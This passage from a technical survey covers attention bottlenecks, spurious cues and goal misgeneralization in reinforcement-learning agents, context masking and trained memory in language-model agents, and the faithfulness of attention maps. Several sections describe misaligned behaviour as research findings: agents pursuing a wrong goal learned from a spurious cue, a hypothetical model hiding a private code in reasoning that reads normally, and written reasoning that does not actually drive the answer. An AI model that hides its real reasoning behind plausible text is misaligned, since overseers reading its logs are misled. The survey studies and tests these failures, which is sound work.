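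Varied training can make a spurious cue fail while the agent is still learning, which a bottleneck cannot do. In the two-cue example, the cues disagree in a fraction d of cases, here 5%. The spurious cue is right in the other 1 − d, and the agent prefers the true cue when the penalty is below d/2. If new training levels raise d to 25%, this threshold rises from 0.025 to 0.125. If the cues never disagree, any penalty favours the smaller cue.

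This also explains why bottlenecks can help with irrelevant backgrounds. Tomar and colleagues' masks helped against background videos, which presumably had no steady relation to the runner's movements, so the agent lost little reward by not seeing them.

The training levels have to vary in a way that separates the cues. Langosco and colleagues used generated levels with different layouts and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent was far more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the cheese maze, however, the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

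Testing on unseen levels has the same limitation. The Procgen test that Horsch and colleagues used in 2026 would not detect reliance on a cue that holds in every generated level, even if that cue is misleading elsewhere.

Large robot datasets can contain such cues by accident. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts to too little variety within each component dataset and large differences between the components. For instance, if one laboratory records only drawer tasks and another only cup tasks, the background is enough to identify the task. Adding a third laboratory with its own background and task would make the collection larger without breaking that link.

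Rare counterexamples may not be enough either. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a simple version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal leads to different behaviour in a share α of the training levels, a policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average, such a policy can count as fully trained when α is no larger than ε.

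One proposal is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent earns. An agent that relies on a spurious cue has no regret where the cue works and high regret where it fails, so this method selects the levels that expose the mistake. In theory, a policy trained to within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return under any mix of the available levels.

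They tested this in three small grid worlds. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. With regret-based selection, 1% was enough. In a game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than random drawing when it had to use the agent's own past results to estimate the best possible return. The agent rarely happened to do well in the revealing levels, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

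Regret-based selection also needs a source of revealing levels. If the original mix contained none, selection helped only when the method could create them by editing other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in these rare cases. In Kangaroo, where punching monkeys earns more reward than rescuing the joey, choosing levels by regret would train the agent to punch more monkeys.

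## Restricting the context of language-model agents

Some agents use a language model as their policy, and their observation is a text that grows as they work. A coding agent, for example, starts with instructions and a bug report. At each turn, the model writes reasoning and a command, and a program runs the command and returns the tool output, such as the contents of a file or a list of failed tests. The next command depends on the whole text so far. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once.

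Tool outputs fill most of an agent's context. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that they make up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of a coding agent. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the share at over 85% for search agents in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*. Every token adds to the cost of each later turn, and language models make poor use of facts in the middle of a long text. The designer therefore has to decide how much of the text should reach the policy, and what should select it.

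### Deleting text or restricting attention

The methods below delete text before the model processes it. They leave the attention layers unchanged, so each remaining token can still attend to every earlier one that remains. A deleted tool output has no direct effect on the next action, but it can have an indirect one if the agent copied part of the output into its notes.

Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) also restrict attention itself in *MEM1*, but only while updating the model. When the agent runs, a program deletes old text from its context after every turn. For the update, they join all the turns into one sequence and mask attention so that each token can attend only to text that was still in the context when the model generated it.

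Masking a search result is not quite the same as deleting it. If the model could see the result while writing a note, the note's vectors can contain information from it, just as image tokens in robot policies can contain information from their surroundings. Later tokens can then pick up some of that information from the note, even if the mask blocks the result itself. Deleting the result and reprocessing the note's words prevents this, because the new vectors are computed without the result.

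### Dropping old tool outputs by rule

Lindenbauer and colleagues studied a rule called observation masking, which deletes text despite its name. At turn t, the model receives this version of the tool output from turn i:

o′_i = p_i if i < t − M

o′_i = o_i if i ≥ t − M

Here o_i is the full output, p_i is a short placeholder marking that lines were omitted, and M is the number of recent outputs to keep. With M = 10, the model at turn 25 receives the outputs of turns 15 to 24 in full and placeholders for turns 1 to 14. The model's reasoning and commands all stay, so the context still grows, but more slowly. The designer fixes the selection rule, which depends only on age, so it can keep an outdated copy of a file and drop an early test result that still matters.

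The study's alternative was to have a language model summarise older turns. Whenever 31 turns had built up since the last summary, the system condensed the oldest 21 and kept the last ten word for word. Each new summary incorporated the previous one, so the context stopped growing.

The team tested both methods in SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Each cell shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

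| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

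Masking was the cheapest option in four of the five rows, and summaries never clearly beat it on success rate. In the last row, both methods reduced success by a statistically significant amount under the team's own test, which contradicts Lindenbauer and colleagues' conclusion that neither method does so.

Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns per run with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. The team suspects that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

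The right M depends on the program around the model. OpenHands, another coding agent, keeps failed attempts in its history, while SWE-agent removes them. In a test on only 50 tasks, OpenHands' success rate dropped sharply with M = 10, and it needed M = 58 to match summarising.

For search agents, Zhang and colleagues masked all but the last five tool outputs and let the agent reopen any page it had already found. On the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, masking raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 62.9% to 74.6% but lowered that of Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model built for this kind of search, from 80.7% to 79.6%. The team argues that masking helps most when the search engine finds the evidence but the model can't separate it from the rest. A model that can already pick out the evidence gains little and may lose some it would have used.

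The largest loss was on GAIA, another benchmark, where GPT-OSS-120B fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. The percentages fit a test of 103 questions, so the drop is probably five questions. Masking also led the agents to search more. Qwen3.5-35B made 53.5 more tool calls per question, which may explain part of its gain.

### When deleting text costs more

Masking can also raise the bill. Providers of language models store their processing of a prompt and charge less for any later prompt that begins the same way. A change to an early tool output breaks the match from that point on. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, calculate that removing B tokens saves money only if

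R · c · B > (1 − c) · S

R is the number of remaining requests, c is the price of a stored token relative to a new one, and S is the number of tokens after the deletion, which the model has to process again. With B = 1,000, S = 5,000 and c = 0.1, each later request saves the price of 100 new tokens, while the deletion costs as much as 4,500. The deletion therefore saves money only if more than 45 requests remain. A rule that masks one more output at every turn incurs such a charge each time.

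Yang and colleagues tested masking with M = 10 on 201 coding tasks. With stored tokens charged at full price, masking lowered the cost by 19% for one model and 25% for another. With stored tokens charged at a tenth of that price, which is within the range that providers charge, it raised the cost by 116% and 87%. The share of tasks solved hardly changed. In SWE-agent, masking likewise saved 29% at full price and added 101% at the discounted price. At the discounted price, summaries cost 22% and 28% more than the full history for two models and 19% less for a third, which solved 7.8 percentage points fewer tasks.

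Deleting in batches avoids most of the charge. When Yang and colleagues waited until the inequality held and then masked all the older outputs together, the increase at the discounted price shrank to 2.8% and 1.8%. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) describes a version that starts replacing the oldest outputs when the next request would exceed a token limit, and stops when the context is down to half that limit.

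Changes in the agents' behaviour offset much of the remaining saving. With the agent's actions held fixed, batched deletion would have cut one model's costs by between 3% and 22% at the discounted price, but in new runs the agent responded to the missing text by taking more steps. Yang and colleagues tried 33 combinations of method, model and agent program, and none was cheaper than leaving the history unchanged across the whole range of current prices.

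### A memory the agent learns to rewrite

Designers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to choose what to keep, as in *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The model reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, it replaces its memory with a new one, within a fixed limit of about 1,000 tokens. At the end, it answers a question using only the question and the memory.

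The only reward comes at the end, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To carry it back to the earlier decisions, the team has the model process the same document several times and calculates for each run i

A_i = R_i − mean(R)

R_i is the run's reward, and mean(R) is the average reward over all the runs. Training makes every token the model wrote in a run, including its memories, more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of four runs gets the right answer, its A_i is 0.75 and each of the others has an A_i of −0.25.

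This signal is crude because a successful run may also have saved useless facts, and training reinforces those as well. But over many documents, facts that the answer depends on appear in successful runs more often than other facts, so the model learns to keep them. *Mem-T* (2026) names sparse rewards and the difficulty of crediting early decisions as limits of reinforcement learning for memory.

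A trained model with 7 billion parameters answered 81.25% of questions correctly on texts of 7,000 tokens and 71.88% on texts of 3.5 million tokens, which require it to rewrite its memory about 700 times. Without the memory or the training, the same model's accuracy fell from 52.34% at 7,000 tokens to 1.56% at 896,000. All the scores are multiples of 1/128, so each test probably used 128 questions, and differences of a few percentage points mean little.

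Without the training, the memory still helped on long texts, but accuracy fell substantially as they got longer. Yu and colleagues also placed one group of key facts at the start of the text and another at the end. Average accuracy was no lower than with random placement, even though in a 448,000-token text the model had to keep the first facts through about 90 rewrites of its memory. The model has the question while it reads, so choosing what to keep is easier for it than for an agent that can't yet know what it will need.

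Zhou and colleagues restricted the context of an agent that searches for information. At each turn, the model writes an internal state, which combines notes with reasoning, and then a search query. When the result arrives, the model writes a new state from the old state, the query and the result, and the program deletes the earlier text. The reward depends only on correct answers, with no bonus for a short memory. The deletion creates an incentive to take good notes, because the agent can't use a fact it didn't write down.

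They trained the agent on tasks that combine two questions and tested it on tasks with up to 16. The table gives the average number of correct answers per task and, for tasks with 16 questions, the largest context and the time needed.

| Agent | Of 2 | Of 8 | Of 16 | Largest context | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained memory, 7B | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1,040 tokens | 8.7 s |
| Same deletion, no such training, 7B | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 1,330 tokens | 22.1 s |
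| Full history, no such training, 7B | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 4,330 tokens | 15.5 s |
| Full history, no such training, 14B | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.57 | 3,840 tokens | 29.7 s |

Zhou and colleagues highlight a 3.5-fold improvement over the 14-billion-parameter model on 16 questions, but that model answered fewer questions correctly when given 16 than when given two. The trained agent answered only 12% of the 16 correctly. The low score is not necessarily due to forgetting, because the agent may have stopped early or run out of turns. It spent no more time on 16 questions than on eight, and the cap of 20 turns allowed little more than one search per question.

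Later work also finds that a memory format helps little without training. In *From Player to Master* (2026), a structured memory for agents that play repeated games did only slightly better than the full history until reinforcement learning was added. Training over five rounds instead of two gave steadier gains across ten games. *Memex(RL)* (2026) lets the agent move old text into an indexed store and fetch it back. Training improved task completion while the number of times the agent compressed its history fell from 6.5 to 3 per episode. *MarkovSim* (2026) points out that such a store helps only if the agent retrieves the right text at the right time.

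### The fixed rule and the trained memory compared

Masking and trained memory have mostly been tested on different tasks. Lindenbauer and colleagues note that the MEM1 study did not compare its agent with methods that simply omit text, and that its tasks are short next to coding tasks. The closest comparison is the second row of the MEM1 table, which applies the same deletion without the training. On 16 questions, the trained agent got about five times as many answers right in 40% of the time. But the training also taught it to search, and the table includes no agent that had the same training with its full history, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the memory.

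Masking hurts an untrained model's performance much less than the deletion used in MEM1. On simulated shopping tasks, that deletion cut GPT-4o's average reward from 25.48 to 13.82, while masking left most coding models about as successful as before. This is probably because masking keeps all the agent's reasoning and its last ten tool outputs, whereas MEM1's procedure keeps little besides the latest notes, which the agent needs to learn how to write.

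The two methods also lose different information. Masking keeps recent outputs exactly and drops older ones entirely, though the agent can often rerun the command. A rewritten memory can hold a fact from any earlier step, but according to *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026), compressed histories are coarse compared with tool outputs that contain exact identifiers, web addresses or table rows.

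Unlike masking, MEM1 needs a training run and a reward that a program can check. A smaller context also doesn't always save money. If stored tokens cost a tenth of the full price, 1,040 new tokens cost as much as 10,400 stored ones, which is more than twice the number of tokens in the full history in the third row. The instructions at the start of MEM1's context would still get the discount, so the real gap is smaller. Zhou and colleagues measured tokens and time but not price.

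### Answering from the reasoning alone

A language model usually still has the question in its context when it answers, so it can answer without relying on the reasoning it wrote. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by deleting the question before the model answers. The model first reads the question and writes reasoning of limited length, for example 100 tokens for a school mathematics problem. The same model then has to predict the answer from that reasoning alone.

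The reward compares the model with a frozen copy from before training:

R = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′)

The first term is the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer after its own reasoning, and the second is the log-probability that the copy gives to that answer after the copy's reasoning. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.6 and the copy gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 0.6 − ln 0.2 = ln 3, or about 1.10.

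Word choice is discrete, so the team trains it by sampling several pieces of reasoning, much as in REINFORCE. A second part of the update trains the model to predict the answer better from a given piece of reasoning. A KL penalty keeps the wording close to the original model's, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

| Test | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
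|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |

On average, hiding the question cost 3.6 points, but almost all of that comes from GSM8K and MMLU.

To test whether the text contains the needed information, Viteri and colleagues damaged it by deleting words, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end. They compared the resulting drop in performance with that of a model that could see the question during both training and answering. Averaged over all kinds and degrees of damage, the model without the question lost 25.0 points more on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP and 5.3 more on GSM8K. On the addition task it lost 1.5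 points less, because a damaged digit ruined the calculation for both models.

Most of this follows from the design, because a model that can't see the question has no other information to use when its reasoning is damaged. The test confirms that the answer depends on the text, but it doesn't show that the model found the answer through the reasoning written there. In a multiple-choice test, the model could choose an option while reading the question and then write an argument for it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer.

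### Readable words and private meanings

A log of the context shows people exactly which words passed through these bottlenecks at each step, but the model may not interpret those words as a reader would. Training rewards any text that leads the model that wrote it to the right answer. For instance, a model could learn to open its reasoning with "First" to signal option A, and the rest of the text could be a plausible but irrelevant argument.

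Viteri and colleagues tested for such codes by giving reasoning written by a Llama model to three other models, Mistral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2. As Llama got better at predicting answers from its own reasoning, the other models also got better at predicting answers from that reasoning. A private code should not help models that never learned it, least of all GPT-2, which is much smaller. This is good evidence that ordinary language carries the answer. It is weaker evidence that the language carries the argument, because a sentence that only states the answer would help the other models too. The team left studies with human readers to future work.

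There is less evidence for trained memories. Zhou and colleagues print excerpts from MEM1's internal states that read like ordinary notes, sorted by question, but these are selected examples. A stronger test is to change the memory and see what the agent does. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) reports such tests on an agent whose memory is a learned summary that people can't read. Clearing the summary, blocking it or replacing it with another one showed that the agent's decisions depended on the summary's content. The same test on written notes would show whether an agent uses them, but not whether it reads them as a person would.

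When a model can still see the question, its written reasoning may have little influence on the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which the reasoning often does not constrain the answer. The study inserts a wrong step into the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Agents face a similar situation when a tool output or a retrieved document contains an error. If the answer stays the same, the model may have recognised the error or ignored the text, and a person reading the log could not tell which.

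## Whether the attention map shows what drives the action

Agents that see images leave no written log, so people often use an agent's attention map to find out what information it used. The map helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows what drives the action. A map can look sensible and still be unfaithful, as was the case with the saliency maps of ordinary Pong agents.

### What a bottleneck guarantees

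A saliency map is an estimate, made after training, for a network that received the whole frame. A bottleneck supports a firmer claim, because the controller computes its action as

a = c(z, m)

where z is what passes the bottleneck at this step and m is the controller's memory. If two frames produce the same z and the memory is the same, the controller must choose the same action, or the same action probabilities, however much the frames differ. For an agent that selects raw patches, somebody could repaint every discarded patch, and as long as the selection stayed the same, so would the action. The map therefore sets an upper limit on what the controller took from the frame.

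The limit does not show that any selected patch mattered, since an agent that always turned left would produce attention maps too.

Soft attention gives a weaker guarantee. If the weights w stay fixed and the values v of the dark cells change, the blend changes by

Δz = Σ_dark w_i · Δv_i

Small weights, like the cloud's in the driving example, keep such changes small unless the values change a lot or the next layer amplifies the difference.

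### Dark areas can change the selection

A discarded patch can still influence which patches the agent selects. In the voting example with three patches, the corner marker won with a total of 1.8, including 0.7 from the grass, against 0.9 for the road edge. Suppose the grass changes colour and gives 0.1 of its vote to the corner marker and 0.8 to the road edge, while all other votes stay the same. The totals become 1.2 and 1.5, so with K = 1 the controller receives the road edge's position instead. The grass caused this change, but its own total is 0.3 in both frames, so it stays dark on both maps.

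Most agents with a trained selector have this weakness, including the proto-object agent, the robot policies that drop image tokens, and the gaze-guided robot. In OCCAM, it comes from the object detector. Soft attention has it because the weights must sum to one, so any weight on a new object leaves less for everything else.

The 2014 glimpse model avoids the problem because it uses earlier glimpses to choose where to look, before it has seen any of the new frame. The agent with a movable window also avoids it, unless it receives the blurred surroundings as well. Observational dropout avoids it too, because it selects at random which observations reach the agent. For other agents, the practical remedy is to change the part of the frame that the map leaves dark and record both the selection and the action. If the selection changes, the selector has responded to that part of the frame. If only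 the action changes, information must be reaching the controller by another path.

### Selected patches can contain their neighbours

One such path arises when the encoder mixes locations before the attention step, so that a selected token can carry information from a discarded one. The 2019 Atari agent, the Attentional Bottleneck and the robot policies all have this problem, but the 2020 patch-selecting agent and OCCAM avoid it by cutting up or masking the raw pixels first. Researchers can test for it by repainting the discarded part of the image and running the encoder again with the selection fixed.

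Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, found a way to measure and limit the mixing. The network is a vision transformer that classifies images, not an agent, but many robot policies encode their camera images with the same kind of network. In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention heads, the separate attention calculations within each layer. Murphy's network has 12 layers with three heads each. The output of each head goes through its own variational bottleneck before the network adds it to a patch's vector, and training minimises

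L = L_class + β · Σ KL

L_class is the classification error, and the sum adds up the information in every head's message to every patch. Murphy counts a head as active if it sends any patch a message carrying more than 0.01 nats.

| β | Active heads out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 36 |

On a set of 100 image categories, accuracy was 69.2% when patches exchanged no information and 78.2% with an unmodified network. Allowing about one nat of messages for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two points over the result with no exchange, and allowing about one nat per patch raised it by roughly two more.

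With so few active heads, their function is easier to find. At β = 10, the attention maps suggested that the one remaining head marks patches whose pattern is repeated elsewhere in the image. Murphy tested this by copying a random patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places. The head's output shifted further with more copies. One of the four heads at β = 4 showed no such response, so the test can distinguish between heads.

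In an agent, an encoder like this could make it much more likely that dropping a token also removes its information. As with other variational bottlenecks, a low penalty limits how much information a head sends, but the penalty measures how much a patch received without identifying which patch sent it. The versions that are easiest to interpret are also the least accurate, and a robot that has to relate a gripper to a handle may need more exchange between patches than a classifier does.

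### Highlights can be in the wrong place

Highlights can appear away from the objects that caused them, as in the 2019 Atari agent's maps, because each cell in a feature map draws on a wider area of the picture than it occupies. In the original DQN's convolutional network, each cell of the final 7-by-7 grid draws on a window 36 pixels wide, on a screen 84 pixels wide. Researchers usually stretch the grid to the size of the screen, which makes each cell 12 pixels wide. An object at the right-hand edge of the first window, at pixel 36, can therefore produce a highlight that ends at pixel 12.

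Pham and Cangelosi derive this displacement. With r = 1 / (1 + (S − L)/W), it is

D = mS(1 − r) + l(1 − rS/L)

W is the width of the image, L the width of a window, S the step between windows, m the window's index, counted from zero, and l the object's position within the window. In the example, W = 84, L = 36, S = 8, m = 0 and l = 36, so r is 1.5 and D is 24 pixels. If the windows don't overlap, S equals L, r is 1 and the displacement is zero.

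The paper's agent uses overlapping windows only after the attention step. With non-overlapping layers alone, its mean human-normalised score over 57 Atari games was 133.5%. Adding the later, overlapping layers raised it to 157.2%, compared with 146.0% for an ordinary convolutional network with attention. The ordinary network was slightly ahead on the other average in the paper, so accurate placement seems to do little harm to performance once the later layers are added.

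The maps still have flaws. The input stacks four frames, so a moving object leaves a trail. In games where the agent got stuck doing nothing, the maps were blurred, and Pham and Cangelosi had to repeat the training for games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge. They also did not alter the frames to check whether the highlighted objects drove the action.

Nikulin and colleagues dealt with the same problem by drawing each cell's whole window, with a brightness that depends on the cell's attention weight. This is more faithful but gives very coarse maps. The team also built a version with small windows, which gives sharp maps but scores lower. That version fit in the graphics card's memory only if it summed over all the cells after attention, so it should be compared with a coarse version that does the same.

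| Game | Coarse map | Coarse map, summed | Sharp map, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

The sharp version does slightly better than its fair counterpart in four of the six games. Outside Beam Rider, most of the drop in performance seems to come from the sum, and sharp maps might reduce performance very little in a design that avoids it.

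The team also compared the maps with recordings of where people looked while playing. No design was clearly best. On one measure, where 0.5 is chance, the sharp maps scored 0.698 in Breakout and the coarse ones 0.453 in Seaquest. Even a close match would not have shown that the maps capture what drives the agent's actions, since an agent can play from cues that people ignore.

### Earlier frames

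An attention map covers one time step, but an agent with memory can act on something it saw earlier. It might attend to a bullet, shift its attention elsewhere and dodge five steps later, when the map no longer highlights the bullet.

How serious this problem is depends on what the memory can contain. The controller of the 2020 patch-selecting agent receives only the positions of selected patches, so the full series of maps since the start of the episode still limits what it can have used. In the 2019 Atari agent, the convolutional LSTM also keeps information from areas that were never bright on the map, so even the full series sets no such limit. Removing the memory would solve the problem but often harms play. Researchers can instead keep the frame fixed, swap in a memory saved at another moment and see whether the action changes.

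| Agent | Can dark areas change the selection? | Are locations mixed before attention? | What can memory or earlier frames add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 glimpse model | No | No | Earlier glimpses |
| 2019 Atari agent | Yes | Yes | Anything in earlier frames |
| 2020 patch-selecting agent | Yes | No | Earlier selected positions |
| OCCAM | Yes, through the detector | No | Three earlier masked frames |
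| Robot policies that drop tokens | Yes | Yes | Depends on the policy |

### Where, but not what or why

Even a perfectly placed attention map shows only the weights, not the values they multiply. In the driving example, the map would show the road edge as much brighter than the cloud. But the cloud's value was five times the road edge's, so the cloud contributed 1.80 to the output and the road edge only 0.98.

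An attention map shows how much weight each location gets, but not what information the policy uses from it, because the weights come from queries and keys while the content comes from the values. Hard attention selects patches instead of blending them, so unequal contributions to a blend are no longer a problem, but the map still does not show what the controller uses from a selected patch. The controller in the 2020 agent uses only the patch's position, which is known from the design and could not be learned from the map. When the design does not specify what the controller uses, researchers have to find out by changing the highlighted object's colour, shape and position one at a time.

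Attention weights can be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies language models that are told not to use a certain word and sometimes use it anyway. At the point of decision, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. The study calls attention weights a "routing" signal because they show where information could flow from, not whether the model used it.

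### The dispute over text classifiers

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a network's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that give each word of a text an attention weight and use those weights to combine the words into one vector before answering. They reasoned that if the weights explain an answer, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the answer.

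The researchers ranked the words by attention and by how strongly the answer responds to a small change in each word, then compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. In networks that read the text in both directions before the attention step, so that each word's vector includes its context, the average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset. When the network processed each word separately, it was between 0.48 and 0.84. Some of this higher correlation follows from the arithmetic, since a separately processed word can affect the answer only in proportion to its attention weight. The same property is the reason to keep locations separate in an agent.

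For the second test, they searched for other attention weights that gave the same prediction. One network classified a film review as negative with its attention on "waste". The prediction stayed the same when the weights highlighted "was" instead, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but rejected the search for other weights as evidence. Jain and Wallace had chosen the new weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the network that computes them, so no trained network had produced those weights. Many different sets of weights over the words of a long review can also produce the same single-number output, so finding others that work doesn't rule out the network's own weights as one explanation among several.

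"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether attention weights mattered at all by training networks that weighted every word equally. In sorting news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. As the paper puts it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so such tasks can't settle whether attention weights explain a model's decisions.

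They then trained an adversary, a complete network that had to match the original's predictions with weights as different as possible. To see whether its weights were as informative, they gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that processes one word at a time. Two of the tasks use hospital notes, and two use film reviews. These are the F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short reviews | Long reviews |
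|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights carried useful information about the words, and in three of the four tasks the adversary's weights were much worse. In the anaemia task the adversary's weights were just as good, so Jain and Wallace's objection still holds there. A later study, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), could train adversaries for classification but not for answering questions or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Weights may be freely swappable mainly in simple classification tasks.

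These results apply only partly to a hard bottleneck. In the text networks, every word stayed in the blend, and its vector already contained some of its context. If an agent passes on raw patches, replacing one patch with another gives the controller different information. The controller can use only the selected patches, even if another selection would have led to the same action. The warning about causes still applies. If ten patches along a road edge could be swapped for the ten next to them without changing the steering, the exact patches on the map explain little. The results apply more directly to the 2019 Atari agent, which blends cells that earlier layers have already mixed.

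### Changing the game to test a claim

The problems above call for different tests.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change the dark area | Whether it affects the selection or the action | Which bright part matters |
| Set small weights to zero | Whether many faint weights add up to something important | What the bright cells contain |
| Insert, remove or move an object | Whether the object affects the action | Which property of the object matters |
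| Compare with a saliency map | Whether bright areas affect the output in this frame | Whether the agent is watching an empty spot |

Researchers seldom test whether an attention map shows what drives an agent's actions. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency or attention maps as evidence. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, and three came with further evidence. Nine claims relied on attention maps, including the trip-wire claim about the 2019 Atari agent, and none of the nine had been tested. Checks on that agent, such as the pasted fish, addressed other questions.

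Atrey and colleagues then tested three typical claims. Most saliency methods blur or recolour pixels, which produces frames the game could never show. The team instead used versions of Breakout and Amidar whose internal state they could edit, so every altered frame was one the game could show. Their agents were ordinary convolutional networks without memory or an attention bottleneck.

In Breakout, the saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when researchers mirrored the bricks or shifted them sideways, the bright area did not reliably follow the tunnel, even if the ball and paddle moved with the bricks. The brightness evidently depended on where the tunnel was. The researchers measured the map and not where the ball went, so the result weakens the evidence that the agent aims at tunnels more than it shows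 that the agent doesn't.

In Amidar, where the player fills in a grid while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player. The team reset the score at intervals, made it random, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less to varying degrees, often because it died early, while the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was at most 0.274. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not how the agent used it or when a change would be harmful.

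The third claim was that enemies get brighter as they come closer, because the agent has learned to avoid them. With one kind of saliency map, closer enemies were somewhat brighter during normal play (correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies). But when the team moved the enemies, four of the five showed no clear relation between distance and brightness, and the fifth showed only a weak one. Somebody watching recordings would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about what caused the pattern.

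These experiments did not involve a hard bottleneck, so they do not weaken the guarantee that one gives. They are still relevant to how people interpret bottleneck maps. "The agent scans the corridor for ghosts" is the same kind of claim as "the agent aims at tunnels", and it needs the same kind of test.

### Following attention through training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use maps more carefully in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents have no bottleneck, and their "attention" is a kind of saliency, computed by tracing a network's output back to its input. They add up the saliency within each labelled object and average it over a fixed set of 50 frames, rather than looking at single frames, and they repeat this throughout training. They then test whether the differences they find predict behaviour.

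In Breakout, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. Agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with PPO and A2C. When the team changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the PPO and A2C agents played as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which cover a similar number of pixels, affected none of the agents. QR-DQN had scored about the same as PPO and A2C in the ordinary game, so its weakness was visible in the saliency profiles but not in the scores.

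Beylier and colleagues also built versions of Pong with a second ball. Hitting it earned nothing in one version and a reward in another. They then gave trained agents 100 trials in which the agent could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents that had never earned anything from the second ball still sometimes went for it, in line with the saliency it had received.

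A third experiment, in which a simulated arm presses coloured buttons, is less convincing. Agents whose buttons moved during training had more saliency on the buttons than agents whose buttons stayed in place. The team takes this as a sign that the agents with fixed buttons had memorised the positions. But the agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so the experiment compares agents that had largely not learned the task with agents that had.

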